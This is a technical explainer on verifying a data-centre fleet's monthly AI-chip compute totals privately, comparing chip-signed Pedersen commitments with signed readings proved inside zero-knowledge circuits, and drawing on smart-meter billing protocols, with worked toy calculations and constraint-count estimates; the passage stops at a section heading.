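# Metering AI chips privately: signed on-chip commitments or signed readings checked inside a proof

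## What do the chips report, and what must be proved?

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, which are processors, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, that do large matrix calculations quickly. Training a leading model takes many of them, and only a few firms can make them. The number of operations that went into a model is also a rough proxy for its capabilities. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that European and American rules on AI have come to use this proxy. Much of the work on governing AI therefore proposes to count computation, and sometimes to cap it.

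The operator of the accelerators knows what they did but has an interest in keeping the details private, and the party that set the limit has no reason to accept the operator's total without proof. Cryptographic methods can prove a statement about a total without disclosing the numbers behind it. Accelerators could supply those numbers by signing records of their own use.

Several proposals from 2026 would need such counts. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) works through an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. Daley presents the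 agreement as a deliberately demanding test case and says it is conjecture whether such monitoring could keep a state's secrets out of the compliance data.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) addresses companies instead of states. Each company would log the GPU-hours of every workload, convert hours on different chips into one unit, and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much went to improving capabilities and how much to serving customers. A third-party auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen concede that their baseline method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, and estimate that further auditing could hold the error to about 6%. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers making companies spend all their compute on inference (running models), which would also require someone to account for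 all of a company's compute.

Cryptographers are already involved in this work. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which brought together over 100 researchers and engineers in May, included zero-knowledge proofs in its programme. However, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on recomputation and physical monitoring until such proofs become viable.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

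An operator with 100,000 accelerators might agree to keep their combined use in any month at or below 10^26 operations. At the end of the month, the operator must convince a verifier, such as a regulator, treaty partner or customer, that the fleet kept to the limit. These figures are illustrative but realistic. A chip running at 10^15 operations a second, about half the 8-bit rate that Petrie and Aarne give for NVIDIA's H100, does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a 30-day month, so 100,000 chips do about 2.6 × 10^26. The limit is about 39% of that total.

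We assume each chip holds a usage counter, which rises as the chip works. The counter might measure operations, busy hours or joules, and the cryptography is much the same for each. A chip's reading is the amount its counter rose during one epoch, a fixed period. For 100,000 chips over a 30-day month, the operator has 100,000 readings to add up if an epoch is a month, or 72 million if it is an hour. The statement to prove, a threshold claim, is that the readings of a named set of chips sum to at most a stated limit.

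The operator would like to reveal only that, but per-chip readings also show which parts of the fleet were busy and which were idle. Hourly readings show when a large job started, stalled and finished. Chips whose readings rise and fall together probably belong to one cluster, so the readings also reveal the fleet's layout. Daley describes how a rival state could combine utilisation data with chip inventories and network details to learn how fast a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, and which facilities support national-security work. A commercial operator has a similar worry about competitors.

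The verifier worries that the operator will cheat on the inputs. The operator could invent a reading of zero for a chip that ran all month, lower a genuine reading, leave the busiest chips out of the sum, or resubmit a reading from a month of low use. A total from the operator's own database does not protect against any of this.

### Signatures, commitments and proofs

A digital signature makes invented or altered readings detectable. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a short string from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the string belongs to exactly that message. The check fails if a single digit of the message changes, and without the secret key nobody can feasibly produce a string that passes. If a chip signs its identity, the epoch and its reading together, the operator therefore can't change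 any of them undetected. A sequence number, which rises by one with each reading the chip signs, reveals gaps and repeats, and a list of the chips' public keys shows when a chip is missing.

The trouble is that an ordinary signature check needs the message. A verifier who checks the signature on a reading sees the reading.

A commitment lets the operator fix a number today and reveal it later by opening the commitment. It is hiding, meaning that the commitment alone reveals nothing about the number, and binding, meaning that the operator cannot open it to any other number. Usage readings are guessable, so if the commitment depended only on the reading, a verifier could compute it for every plausible reading and look for a match. To prevent this, the commitment also depends on a random blinding value. The number and the blinding value together form the opening. In a Pedersen commitment, C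 = g^v h^r, v is the number, r is the blinding value, and g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement usually has the form "the prover knows hidden values that meet these conditions", and a prover who doesn't know such values has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier. General-purpose proof systems need the conditions written as arithmetic equations over a finite field, which here means whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime p. Each equation is called a constraint, and together they form the proof circuit. The number of constraints roughly measures the prover's work.

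In the fleet's claim, one constraint requires the 100,000 hidden readings to add up to a hidden total T. Constraints are equations, but the circuit can express the inequality T ≤ L by writing L − T in binary. With L = 10^26, 87 binary digits are enough. For each digit d, the constraint d(d − 1) = 0 ensures that d is 0 or 1, and one more constraint requires the digits, weighted by powers of two, to add up to L − T. If T were larger than L, the difference would wrap round to a number just below p. In common proof systems p is about 255 binary digits long, so 87 digits could not express the difference and the proof would fail. A range proof uses the same idea to show that a committed number lies in a stated interval. The whole comparison takes about ninety constraints, but a circuit that also checks signatures needs far more.

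### The two designs

In the signed-commitment design, the chip makes a Pedersen commitment to its reading and signs the commitment, the epoch and the sequence number together. It gives the opening only to the operator. The verifier receives 100,000 signed commitments, checks each signature outside the proof with ordinary software, and multiplies the commitments together to get a commitment to the total. The operator then only has to prove in zero knowledge that this total is at most 10^26.

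In the signed-reading design, each chip signs its plain reading. The operator keeps the readings and signatures private and proves to the verifier in zero knowledge that every public key on the list has a valid signature on a reading for that month, and that these readings sum to at most 10^26.

The two designs differ in what the chip signs. In the first, the chip signs a commitment to its reading, which requires extra cryptography on the chip but lets the verifier check the signatures in the ordinary way, outside the proof. In the second, the chip signs the plain reading and needs no extra cryptography, but the operator must include 100,000 signature checks in the proof circuit.

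Both designs assume that the verifier can trace every chip's public key to a manufacturer. NVIDIA already makes this possible for components in its switch systems by issuing certificates for their identity keys, anchored in its own certificate authority. Both designs also assume that the list of chips is complete, since a proof about 100,000 listed accelerators doesn't cover one that the operator left out. In both designs, the verifier may still doubt the counter inside a genuine chip.

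### What accelerators report today

No deployed accelerator signs usage readings or commitments to them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write that current commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no tamper-evident way to monitor use, and that a privileged host (the server that controls the GPU) can reset, forge or suppress the device's counters. This is a premise of their study and their experiments don't test it, so it is worth checking the manufacturers' documents for support.

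NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, a reference page for programmers, describes a counter of the total energy a GPU has consumed, in millijoules, "since the driver was last reloaded". Whoever administers the host can reload the driver, so the operator can restart the count at will. AMD's *Power Queries* documents a similar energy accumulator, and software on the host reads out both counters.

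Newer products still do not provide a signed usage count. NVIDIA now offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A software agent on the host collects utilisation, power and temperature figures and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud. When NVIDIA announced the software, it described it as opt-in and customer-installed. The service also includes an integrity check, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin only, in which the GPU produces signed evidence about its firmware and configuration. A remote service compares the signed measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything the result of such a check can contain, does not include a usage count. The items it lists include the hardware model, a device identifier, driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, and a nonce, a fresh number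 that stops anyone from replaying an old report.

The usage figures come from software on the operator's own machines, and the report that the chip signs contains no usage figures. The chip has some of what a metering scheme needs, namely a key, a certificate from the manufacturer and counters of a sort, but it doesn't use the key to sign the counter readings.

Joining them could take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new security hardware into all leading accelerator designs would take roughly one to four years. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. A firmware update would be faster, since AI chips often carry small reprogrammable processors next to the main circuits. But the manufacturer would have to write or at least sign the update, and physical attacks can sometimes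 defeat the check that admits only signed firmware.

Monfared and colleagues instead try to measure use without trusting the chip. A challenger sends puzzles to the GPU and times the answers. Some puzzles require many parallel guesses, some require a long chain of steps that parallel hardware cannot shorten, and some require large matrix multiplications of the kind that make up AI workloads. Slow answers suggest that the chip is busy with something else. The researchers describe these signals as heuristic indicators, which seems right. The signals might expose a supposedly idle chip that is working, but they do not produce a reading that anyone could add to those from 99,999 other chips.

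### Counting operations across many chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest sketch of counters that do sign. Its design, called flexHEG, puts each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, auditable "guarantee processor" that watches the data going in and out and issues verifiable "receipts" for the work done. Receipts showing that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result can be combined into one receipt for X + Y + Z operations. That receipt can then be reduced to one stating only that the result took fewer than L operations.

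Petrie and Aarne work out how to do the counting, assuming that each guarantee processor can keep a running count for its own accelerator based on performance counters, the code the chip executes or, less precisely, its power draw. Every accelerator starts with a power cycle, which clears old data, and gets a new session identifier and a count of zero. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it also sends its whole log, which lists each source that could have influenced the data and that source's count. The receiver adds any sources missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for those already there.

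The separate entries prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes its result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends the data back marked 3,000. If the first accelerator kept only a single running tally, it would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 operations instead of the correct 3,000. The log stays manageable, at about 30 megabytes for a million sources. When data leaves the system, a signed certificate with the detailed log can go with it.

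Data from outside is harder to handle because an operator could pass off the results of earlier computation as training data. Petrie and Aarne would either have an auditor vouch for such data or delay its use. If a workload had to halt at 10^26 operations and its output could re-enter only after three months, reaching 10^27 operations by restarts would take at least 30 months.

The monthly claim about 100,000 chips does not need most of this machinery. Each chip reports its own work once, so nothing is counted twice, and it makes no difference where the data came from. However, a total below 10^26 does not show whether the operations went into one model or a thousand unrelated jobs. Plain totals still matter for what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, in which a developer shows that it did not carry out a forbidden training run by accounting for all its workloads and showing that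 they add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

The flexHEG certificate with its detailed log would give the verifier a count for every accelerator session, and the fleet's operator wants to hide these counts. Petrie and colleagues propose having the guarantee processors add the counts and release only the conclusion. This keeps the counts private, but the verifier has to trust the processors to add correctly as well as to count correctly. In the signed-commitment and signed-reading designs, each chip only has to produce a signed record of its own work, and the verifier can check the addition mathematically.

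## How do signed commitments add up to one total?

In the signed-commitment design, the verifier adds up readings that it never sees, by multiplying the chips' commitments together.

### From the counter to the verifier

Before the first epoch, the parties fix a large prime q and a group of q elements, which is a set of numbers with a multiplication whose result is always in the set. They also fix two elements of the group, g and h. Multiplying q copies of either one together gives 1, so exponents wrap around to zero at q. Every chip must use the same g and h, and nobody may know which power of g equals h. Each reading then goes through five steps.

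1. At the end of the epoch, the chip takes its reading v from the counter, picks a blinding value r at random from 0 to q − 1, and computes C = g^v h^r.
2. The chip signs C together with its identity, the epoch and the sequence number. It hands v, r, C and the signature to the operator.
3. The operator recomputes g^v h^r, compares the result with C, and checks the signature. It keeps v and r to itself and forwards C, the labels and the signature.
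4. The verifier checks every signature, makes sure that no listed chip or sequence number is missing or appears twice, and multiplies all the commitments together.
5. The operator either opens the product, by revealing the sum of the readings and the sum of the blinding values, or gives a range proof that the total is at most the limit.

The chip signs the labels along with C so that the operator cannot pass off an idle chip's commitment as a busy chip's, or reuse a commitment from a month when the chip did little work.

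The certificates that tie each key to a genuine device could follow the scheme in *Emission Impossible* (2025), a proposal for private carbon accounting in data centres. In that scheme, a certificate authority signs the key of an electricity-meter manufacturer, and the manufacturer signs the key of each meter. The proposal must still assume that nobody has bypassed the meter, and relies on the electricity supplier, who bills from the same readings, to check the installation.

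### Why the product commits to the sum

Call the readings v₁ to vₙ, with total T, and the blinding values r₁ to rₙ, with total R. Then

C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ = g^v₁ h^r₁ × g^v₂ h^r₂ × … × g^vₙ h^rₙ = g^(v₁ + … + vₙ) h^(r₁ + … + rₙ) = g^T h^R.

The middle step groups the powers of g and the powers of h, and the result has the form of a Pedersen commitment to T with blinding value R. Exponents wrap around at q, so T has to stay below q. The fleet of 100,000 chips meets this limit easily, because its combined monthly total fits in 89 bits and a typical q has about 255 bits.

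We can work through the whole calculation with small numbers. We multiply modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and set g = 2 and h = 3. Both have order 11, meaning that their powers first return to 1 at exponent 11, so we take exponents modulo 11.

| | Reading v | Blinding value r | 2^v | 3^r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Chip 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
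| Chip 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fleet | 6 | 16, which wraps to 5 | 18 | 13 | 4 |

The verifier sees only the commitments 2, 12 and 4. Their product is 96, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. The operator claims a total of 6 with blinding value 5, and the verifier computes 18 × 13 = 234. This also leaves a remainder of 4, so the claim passes.

The number 4 appears twice in the last column, as chip 3's commitment to 1 and as the fleet's commitment to 6. An idle chip with blinding value 3 would also have produced it. Each of the eleven possible readings gives 4 with exactly one blinding value, so a verifier who sees a 4 learns nothing about the reading. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, proves for groups of any prime order that if the blinding value is uniformly random, so is the commitment, whatever number it contains.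 A verifier who kept the commitments for decades would therefore learn nothing more from them, even with unlimited computing power.

Binding is a weaker guarantee. Suppose that an operator could open the same product both to T with R and to a different total T′ with R′. Then g^T h^R = g^T′ h^R′, and rearranging gives

h = g^((T − T′)/(R′ − R)), with the division done modulo q.

The operator would have found the power of g that equals h. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows a feasible way to solve in a large, well-chosen group. In the toy group it is easy. The two openings of 4 give (1 − 6)/(5 − 7), which is 8 modulo 11, and 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Pedersen also shows a limit in his own setting, where a dealer splits a secret among several people who must be able to check their shares without talking to each other. No such scheme can both hide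 the secret completely and stop a dealer with unlimited computing power from cheating.

### Only the total needs a range proof

Opening the product reveals the fleet's exact total, T, to the verifier. An operator who wants to hide T must instead prove that T ≤ L, where L is the limit. As a first step, the verifier can compute a commitment to L − T without the operator's help, by dividing g^L by the product of the commitments. In the toy example with a limit of 10, 2^10 is 12 modulo 23, and dividing that by the product, 4, gives 3, which is a commitment to 4 with blinding value 6.

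The operator must still prove that this hidden difference is not negative. The operator can again work digit by digit, now with a commitment to each binary digit. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) uses a different method for electricity bills. To show that an integer m is not negative, the user proves knowledge of three squares that add up to 4m + 1, without revealing them. Such squares exist whenever m is zero or positive, but never when m is negative. For example, if m = 4, then 4m + 1 = 17 = 9 + 4 + 4. This method requires commitments to true integers that do not wrap round at a known number, because after wrapping, a negative number can also be a sum of squares.

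Wrapping is also why one might expect every reading to need a range proof. A commitment to q − 5 acts in the sum like a commitment to −5. In the toy group, someone who could choose the committed numbers could add a fourth commitment, to 8, and the total would drop from 6 to 3, because 14 wraps round to 3. A protocol in which untrusted participants commit to their own numbers must guard against this for each participant. In the signed-commitment design, the chip takes the number from its counter, and its signature stops the operator from substituting another commitment. A month's operations on one chip fit in 72 binary digits, so honest readings cannot wrap and only the total needs a proof.

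The saving depends on every chip in the sum being honest. Rial and Danezis describe a meter's signing key as low-value, since each meter has its own and a stolen key does not affect the integrity of other meters. That is right for household bills, where each customer's readings go into a separate product, but I would not apply it to a fleet, where all the chips' readings go into one total.

The argument fails there because all the readings go into one product, so anyone who extracted one chip's key could sign a commitment to a large negative number and cancel the readings of thousands of other chips. A range proof on each reading would limit the damage to the compromised chip's own use.

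### One lost blinding value

The operator needs R, the sum of all the blinding values, to open the product. If one blinding value is missing, the operator cannot compute R, and it cannot make a range proof either, because that also requires an opening. Knowing the missing reading v does not help, because the operator would still have to recover r from h^r = C/g^v, which is another discrete logarithm. One faulty record out of 100,000 therefore blocks the claim for the whole fleet.

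Even rare faults matter at this scale. If one opening in a million went missing, a fleet with 100,000 monthly readings would fail about one month in ten. If the fleet took readings hourly instead, it would have 72 million a month and lose about 72 openings.

The operator should therefore check each opening when it arrives, while the chip can still repeat the message. In Rial and Danezis's protocol, the user's software keeps its own count of readings, tests each opening against its commitment, and checks the meter's signature on the expected count. If either check fails, the software rejects the reading and reports a malfunctioning meter to the supplier.

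A check on receipt does not protect against a disk that fails a week later. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering*, a guide for meter manufacturers, describes a way to recover from such losses. The meter computes each blinding value from a 20-byte key and the reading's time slot, and the customer holds the same key, so the customer can regenerate any blinding value at any time. The meter can send only encrypted readings and one signature per batch, because the customer's device can rebuild the commitments from the readings and the key. An operator of accelerators could back up one short key per chip instead of millions of blinding values. The drawback is that the commitments are no longer perfectly hiding, since anyone who obtains the key can compute the blinding value r and test guesses at the reading.

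Encryption is another way to avoid collecting blinding values from the sensors. In *A Threshold Homomorphic Blockchain Architecture for Secure and Scalable IoT Sensor Data* (2026), sensors sign ciphertexts along with their identity and a nonce. Validators check the signatures and certificates and reject stale or repeated messages. The lead validator then multiplies the ciphertexts to get an encryption of a weighted sum. The validators hold shares of a decryption key, so enough of them acting together could decrypt a single sensor's reading, whereas no group of verifiers can open a Pedersen commitment without the blinding value.

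The parties could also agree in advance on a fallback in which the verifier leaves the unopenable commitment out of the product and counts that chip as having run at full speed all month. For one chip in the example fleet, this adds at most 2.6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0026% of the limit. The operator would have little reason to abuse the rule, since it can only raise the total.

### Two protocols for electricity bills

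The design comes from research on smart meters, which record a household's electricity use every 15 or 30 minutes so that suppliers can charge different prices at different times. These records show when people wake, cook and leave the house, so two groups worked out how a customer could prove that a bill was correct without handing over the records. Neither protocol was written for accelerators, and there is little field experience to draw on. *SoK*, a 2012 survey of privacy technologies for smart grids by Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Danezis, found that actual deployments relied on rules and policies instead of this kind of cryptography.

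Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2011), in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*, describe a meter whose security module holds a signing key. The module only makes and signs commitments. A separate privacy component, which can be a cheap box, a home router or a program on a computer, does the rest. The module could in principle compute the bill itself, but it would then need a way to receive and verify tariffs, and manufacturers keep secure modules minimal because they are so expensive to develop and check.

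The meter commits to each reading in a reporting period, then signs the whole list of commitments and the number of the first interval with a single signature. It sends the readings, blinding values, commitments and signature towards the supplier, but the privacy component intercepts the message and removes the readings and blinding values. The privacy component fetches the tariff, computes the bill and the matching combination of blinding values, and sends both to the supplier with the commitments and signature. The supplier checks the signature, combines the commitments according to the tariff, and tests whether the result opens to the stated bill. If the price is 1 for every interval, the bill equals the total reading, and the fleet's operator would follow the same procedure to open the product of the commitments.

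The soundness proof shows that nobody has to trust the privacy component. The component cannot invent or alter commitments, because the security module has signed them. These commitments determine the combined commitment, which contains the correct bill. To open it to a different bill, the component would have to break the binding property. The same argument applies to accelerators if the chip's counter and key are as trustworthy as the paper assumes the meter's are.

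To prove that a protocol is zero-knowledge, cryptographers show that the verifier could have produced everything it receives from the result alone. A supplier who knows the bill can make up random commitments that fit it, but cannot make up the meter's signature, because it has only the public key. In their privacy proof, Jawurek and colleagues get around this by running the signature check backwards from a random signature, a step they call rather strange. The 2010 version of *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* adds that the signature is strictly speaking not part of the zero-knowledge proof, because the security module computes it, not the privacy component.

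Proofs in the signed-commitment design take little computation because the verifier checks the signatures openly, so the operator doesn't have to prove anything about them. Each signature discloses which chip signed and for which epoch, but the verifier needs both facts anyway to check that the list is complete.

Rial and Danezis use almost the same procedure. Their meter signs each commitment together with a counter that starts at zero and rises by one with every reading. Their general protocol handles complicated tariffs and needs a zero-knowledge proof for each reading. They also give a fast protocol that works when the supplier already knows which price applies to which reading and the price is linear in consumption. In the fast protocol, the user sends the bill, the combined blinding value, and all the signed commitments. The supplier computes the commitment to the bill and checks that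 it opens correctly.

Rial and Danezis say that the final check needs no zero-knowledge proof, while Jawurek and colleagues call essentially the same check a zero-knowledge proof. The difference is only in the label, because in both cases the supplier learns the exact bill and does one comparison. A fleet operator willing to disclose the exact total could use the same check, and would need a real zero-knowledge proof only to show that the total is within the limit without revealing it.

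Rial and Danezis give a longer security proof for the general protocol. They compare the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that receives the readings and announces the correct bill, and show that no observer could tell the two apart. A dishonest user would have to forge a signature, break the binding of a commitment or cheat in a zero-knowledge proof. The proof covers one dishonest party at a time. For the fast protocol, they state that security rests on the signatures and on the binding and hiding of the commitments, the same basis Jawurek and colleagues use. The user also signs the final message, so the supplier cannot later claim the user reported a different bill. An operator might want the same protection against a hostile verifier.

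The counter reveals a gap in the middle of the month, but an operator could still withhold the last few readings. Rial and Danezis note that their scheme works only if the supplier knows how many readings to expect, and suggest that the meter otherwise sign the number of readings at the end of each billing period. Accelerators would probably need this, because a chip signs nothing while it has no power. If a verifier receives 700 hourly readings for a 30-day month instead of 720, it cannot tell whether the chip was off for 20 hours or the operator withheld the last 20 readings to hide heavy use. The counter on the chip's next reading would show which happened, but only after the claim was due.

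Both protocols also cover one meter over many intervals, while the fleet's claim covers many chips. Commitments from different signers multiply just as well as those from one signer, but the verifier now needs an agreed list of signers. *Privacy-preserving smart metering revisited* (Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2016) adds such a list, signed by the supplier, and a signed count of readings, which the earlier security model had left out. A customer with several meters can then reveal one combined bill instead of a bill for each. In this version, however, the meters sign plain readings, as in the signed-reading design.

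## How can a proof check chip signatures it does not reveal?

In the signed-reading design, the operator checks the chips' signatures itself and proves in zero knowledge that all of them passed.

### What the operator proves

Four values are public: the limit L, the epoch, the number n of chips on the authorised list, and a digest of that list, which is a short string that depends on every key in it. For each chip, the operator keeps secret the reading, the sequence number, the public key, the key's position in the list, and the signature. It then proves that it knows secret values that meet four conditions:

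1. Each signature is valid, under its public key, for a message that contains the chip's identity, the epoch, the sequence number and the reading.
2. Each public key stands at its claimed position in the list behind the digest.
3. The positions rise strictly from one reading to the next.
4. The n readings add up to at most L.

The third condition stops the operator from counting an idle chip twice and leaving out a busy one. The list has only n positions, so n strictly rising positions must run from 1 to n, and no chip can be missing. For hourly readings, the circuit would order them by chip and then by hour. If a chip can sign more than one reading for the same epoch, the circuit must also check the sequence numbers, which the verifier reads directly in the signed-commitment design.

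The parties can compute the digest with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. They hash the keys in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one string remains. For 100,000 keys this takes 17 rounds, and the operator can prove a key's position by recomputing 17 hashes inside the circuit. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificates once, in the open, when the parties draw up the list.

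An operator whose claim covers every chip on the list could show the keys instead of hiding them. Hiding them helps when the list contains every chip a manufacturer has sold and the operator doesn't want to show which ones it owns. In that case, though, the third condition no longer proves that no chip is missing.

In *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, the Google cryptographers Frigo and shelat (2025) divide public and hidden values in much the same way for digital driving licences. They want a phone to prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing the licence or the signatures. The public values are the issuing state's public key, the attribute "age over 18" and the current time.

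### Which signature the chips use

The work needed to prove the first condition depends on the signature scheme. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five components that sign measurements in a GB200 switch system, and all five use ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, on the standard curve P-384. NVIDIA (2025) gives the same curve for its network devices.

None of these parts is the GPU itself, but a Hopper GPU also signs measurements. Users check them against the GPU's certificate, as a developer describes in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The GPU probably also uses the P-384 curve, but this is inferred from the surrounding hardware and applies to only one manufacturer. Most published figures for the computation needed to check a signature inside a proof are for two smaller curves, P-256 and secp256k1, so they need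 adjusting for P-384.

### One signature, step by step

An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p, together with an identity element that works like zero. A group operation combines any two points into a third. Cryptographers write this operation as addition, so the power g^v in a Pedersen commitment becomes vG, the point G added to itself v times. Computing vG is called scalar multiplication. Multipliers wrap around at q, the number of elements in the group, as exponents did for the commitments.

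The signer's secret key is a number d and its public key is the point Q = dG. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a number e, picks a random number k, and computes the point R = kG. The signature consists of r, the x-coordinate of R, and s = (e + dr)/k, both modulo q. Anyone can then check it in three steps:

1. Find the inverse of s modulo q, and use it to compute u₁ = e/s and u₂ = r/s.
2. Compute the point u₁G + u₂Q, which takes two scalar multiplications.
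3. Accept if the x-coordinate of this point equals r modulo q.

The check works because u₁G + u₂Q = ((e + dr)/s)G = kG = R.

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to do this by hand. It has 19 elements, counting the identity, so q = 19. With G = (5, 1) and d = 7, the public key is Q = 7G = (0, 6). For a message with hash e = 3 and a random k = 10, the point R is 10G = (7, 11), so r = 7 and s = (3 + 49)/10, which is 9 modulo 19. To verify the signature, the verifier inverts 9 modulo 19 to get 17, so u₁ = 13 and u₂ = 5. Then 13G + 5Q = 13G + 35G = 48G, which equals 10G = (7, 11) because 48 is 10 modulo 19. The x-coordinate, 7, equals r, so the signature passes.

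A signature with s = 10 would also pass, because the same steps lead to 9G = (7, 6), which has the same x-coordinate. Anyone who holds one valid signature can make the second without the secret key by replacing s with q − s. A circuit that detected repeats by comparing signatures would therefore let an operator count one reading twice. The third condition compares positions to prevent this. Miggo's *CVE 2025 57801*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a related weakness in gnark, a widely used library for writing proof circuits. Gnark's signature circuits accepted several different signatures where there should have been one.

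The inverse in step 1 is hard to compute but easy to check, so the operator supplies it as a hidden value w and the circuit only verifies that s × w = 1 modulo q. The comparison in step 3 also takes little work, which leaves nearly all the work in step 2. The usual way to compute u₁G is to go through the binary digits of u₁, doubling a running point at each digit and adding G wherever the digit is 1. A circuit cannot skip steps depending on a hidden digit, so it does the addition every time and then selects the right result. On P-384, each scalar multiplication therefore takes 384 doublings and 384 additions, and each of these takes three or four multiplications modulo p.

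### Arithmetic in the wrong field

Each of the several thousand multiplications usually takes more than one constraint, because a circuit does its arithmetic modulo a prime set by the proof system, which is usually not the curve's prime p. At one constraint each, the circuit would be modest. In gnark's figures below, the circuit's prime has 254 binary digits, so a P-384 coordinate does not fit into one of the circuit's numbers. The signature also uses two different primes, one for coordinates and one for multipliers, which are 17 and 19 in the small example.

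The circuit therefore has to emulate the curve's arithmetic. It splits each large number into pieces called limbs, multiplies limb by limb, and handles the carries, much as in long multiplication. Suppose the limbs are single decimal digits and the operator claims that 47 × 38 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 59. The operator supplies the quotient, 30, and the circuit checks column by column that 47 × 38 equals 30 × 59 + 16.

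| Column | 47 × 38 | 30 × 59 + 16 | Difference, with carry from the right | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 56 | 6 | 50 | 5 |
| Tens | 32 + 21 = 53 | 27 + 1 = 28 | 25 + 5 = 30 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 12 | 15 | −3 + 3 = 0 | none |

The last column comes to zero, so the two sides are equal. The circuit must also check that every limb and every carry is a small whole number. In a finite field any number can be divided by ten, so without these range checks the columns would only show that the two sides agree modulo the circuit's prime. A dishonest operator could then pick a false quotient and remainder that make the two sides agree modulo that prime.

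With 64-bit limbs, a P-256 number has four limbs and a P-384 number has six, so one multiplication takes 16 or 36 limb products, respectively, plus the reduction and range checks. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) puts the arithmetic overhead of emulation at 40 to 100 times, even with clever shortcuts.

### From 1.5 million constraints to under 200,000

Tehrani (2022), in *Efficient ECDSA signature verification using Circom*, starts from a circuit for secp256k1, the curve Ethereum uses, with about 1.5 million constraints and a proving key of nearly a gigabyte. (Circom is a language for writing circuits.) He and others reduced the number of constraints by moving work out of the circuit. Rearranging the ECDSA check gives Q = (s/r)R − (e/r)G. If the prover publishes R and (e/r)G, the circuit has to do only one scalar multiplication. An unfinished version had about 200,000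 constraints and took 15 seconds on a MacBook Pro. The finished version, which also converts the key into an Ethereum address, had 315,175 constraints.

Only one part of this shortcut, publishing R, would be safe for a chip's readings. The number e is the hash of a message whose only unknown part may be the reading, so a verifier who saw (e/r)G could try every plausible reading until one matched. Seeing R alone would not help the verifier, because for any guess at the reading there is some s that would fit.

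Better emulation also helped. In gnark, the full check on P-256 took 293,814 constraints without publishing anything, and one user counted 564,007 for P-384 in 2024.

*Fake GLV* describes the technique behind the next saving. It builds on a method by Gallant, Lambert and Vanstone that speeds up scalar multiplication on curves with a particular symmetry. P-256 lacks that symmetry, but a proof only has to check a scalar multiplication, which can be easier than computing it. The operator supplies the claimed result P = uG as a hidden value, and two numbers a and b, each about half as long as u, with b × u = a modulo q. The circuit then checks that bP = aG. In the small example, the verifier needed 13G. Since 3 × 13 = 39, which is 1 modulo 19, the circuit could instead check that three copies of the claimed point add up to G.

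Such numbers always exist, and the operator finds them by running Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor and stopping halfway. Because the check then has half as many digits to go through and uses one loop of doublings for both sides, it falls from 293,814 constraints to 195,266 on P-256. The shortcut is safe only on some curves. It assumes a group of prime order, as El Housni (2026) points out in *Cofactor-torsion attacks on hinted scalar multiplications in SNARK circuits*, and P-256 and P-384 both have one.

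*Fake GLV* gives its P-384 count in a different constraint format, which needs more constraints for the same calculation. In that format, a P-384 signature takes 1,419,929 constraints and a P-256 signature takes 742,541, a ratio of 1.9. The two older gnark counts have the same ratio. Multiplying 195,266, the P-256 count in the first format, by 1.9 gives an estimate of about 370,000 constraints for a signature on P-384, the curve that NVIDIA uses.

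By October 2025, scalar multiplication needed even fewer constraints. In *Fast elliptic curve scalar multiplications in SN(T)ARK circuits*, El Housni, Piellard and colleagues (2025) report 78,940 constraints for one scalar multiplication on P-256, compared with 100,914 in *Fake GLV* and 157,685 for the earlier work they compare against. They also show how to handle the two multiplications in a signature check together, using 171-bit multipliers instead of 256-bit ones.

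Proving signatures was still slow in 2024, when zkSecurity's *ZPrize Came To An End! Who And How Did They Win $500,000?* reported on a competition to prove 50 ECDSA signatures as fast as possible. Both winning entries took around ten minutes on a MacBook Pro, or about 12 seconds per signature, including hashing the messages.

### A proof system built for ECDSA

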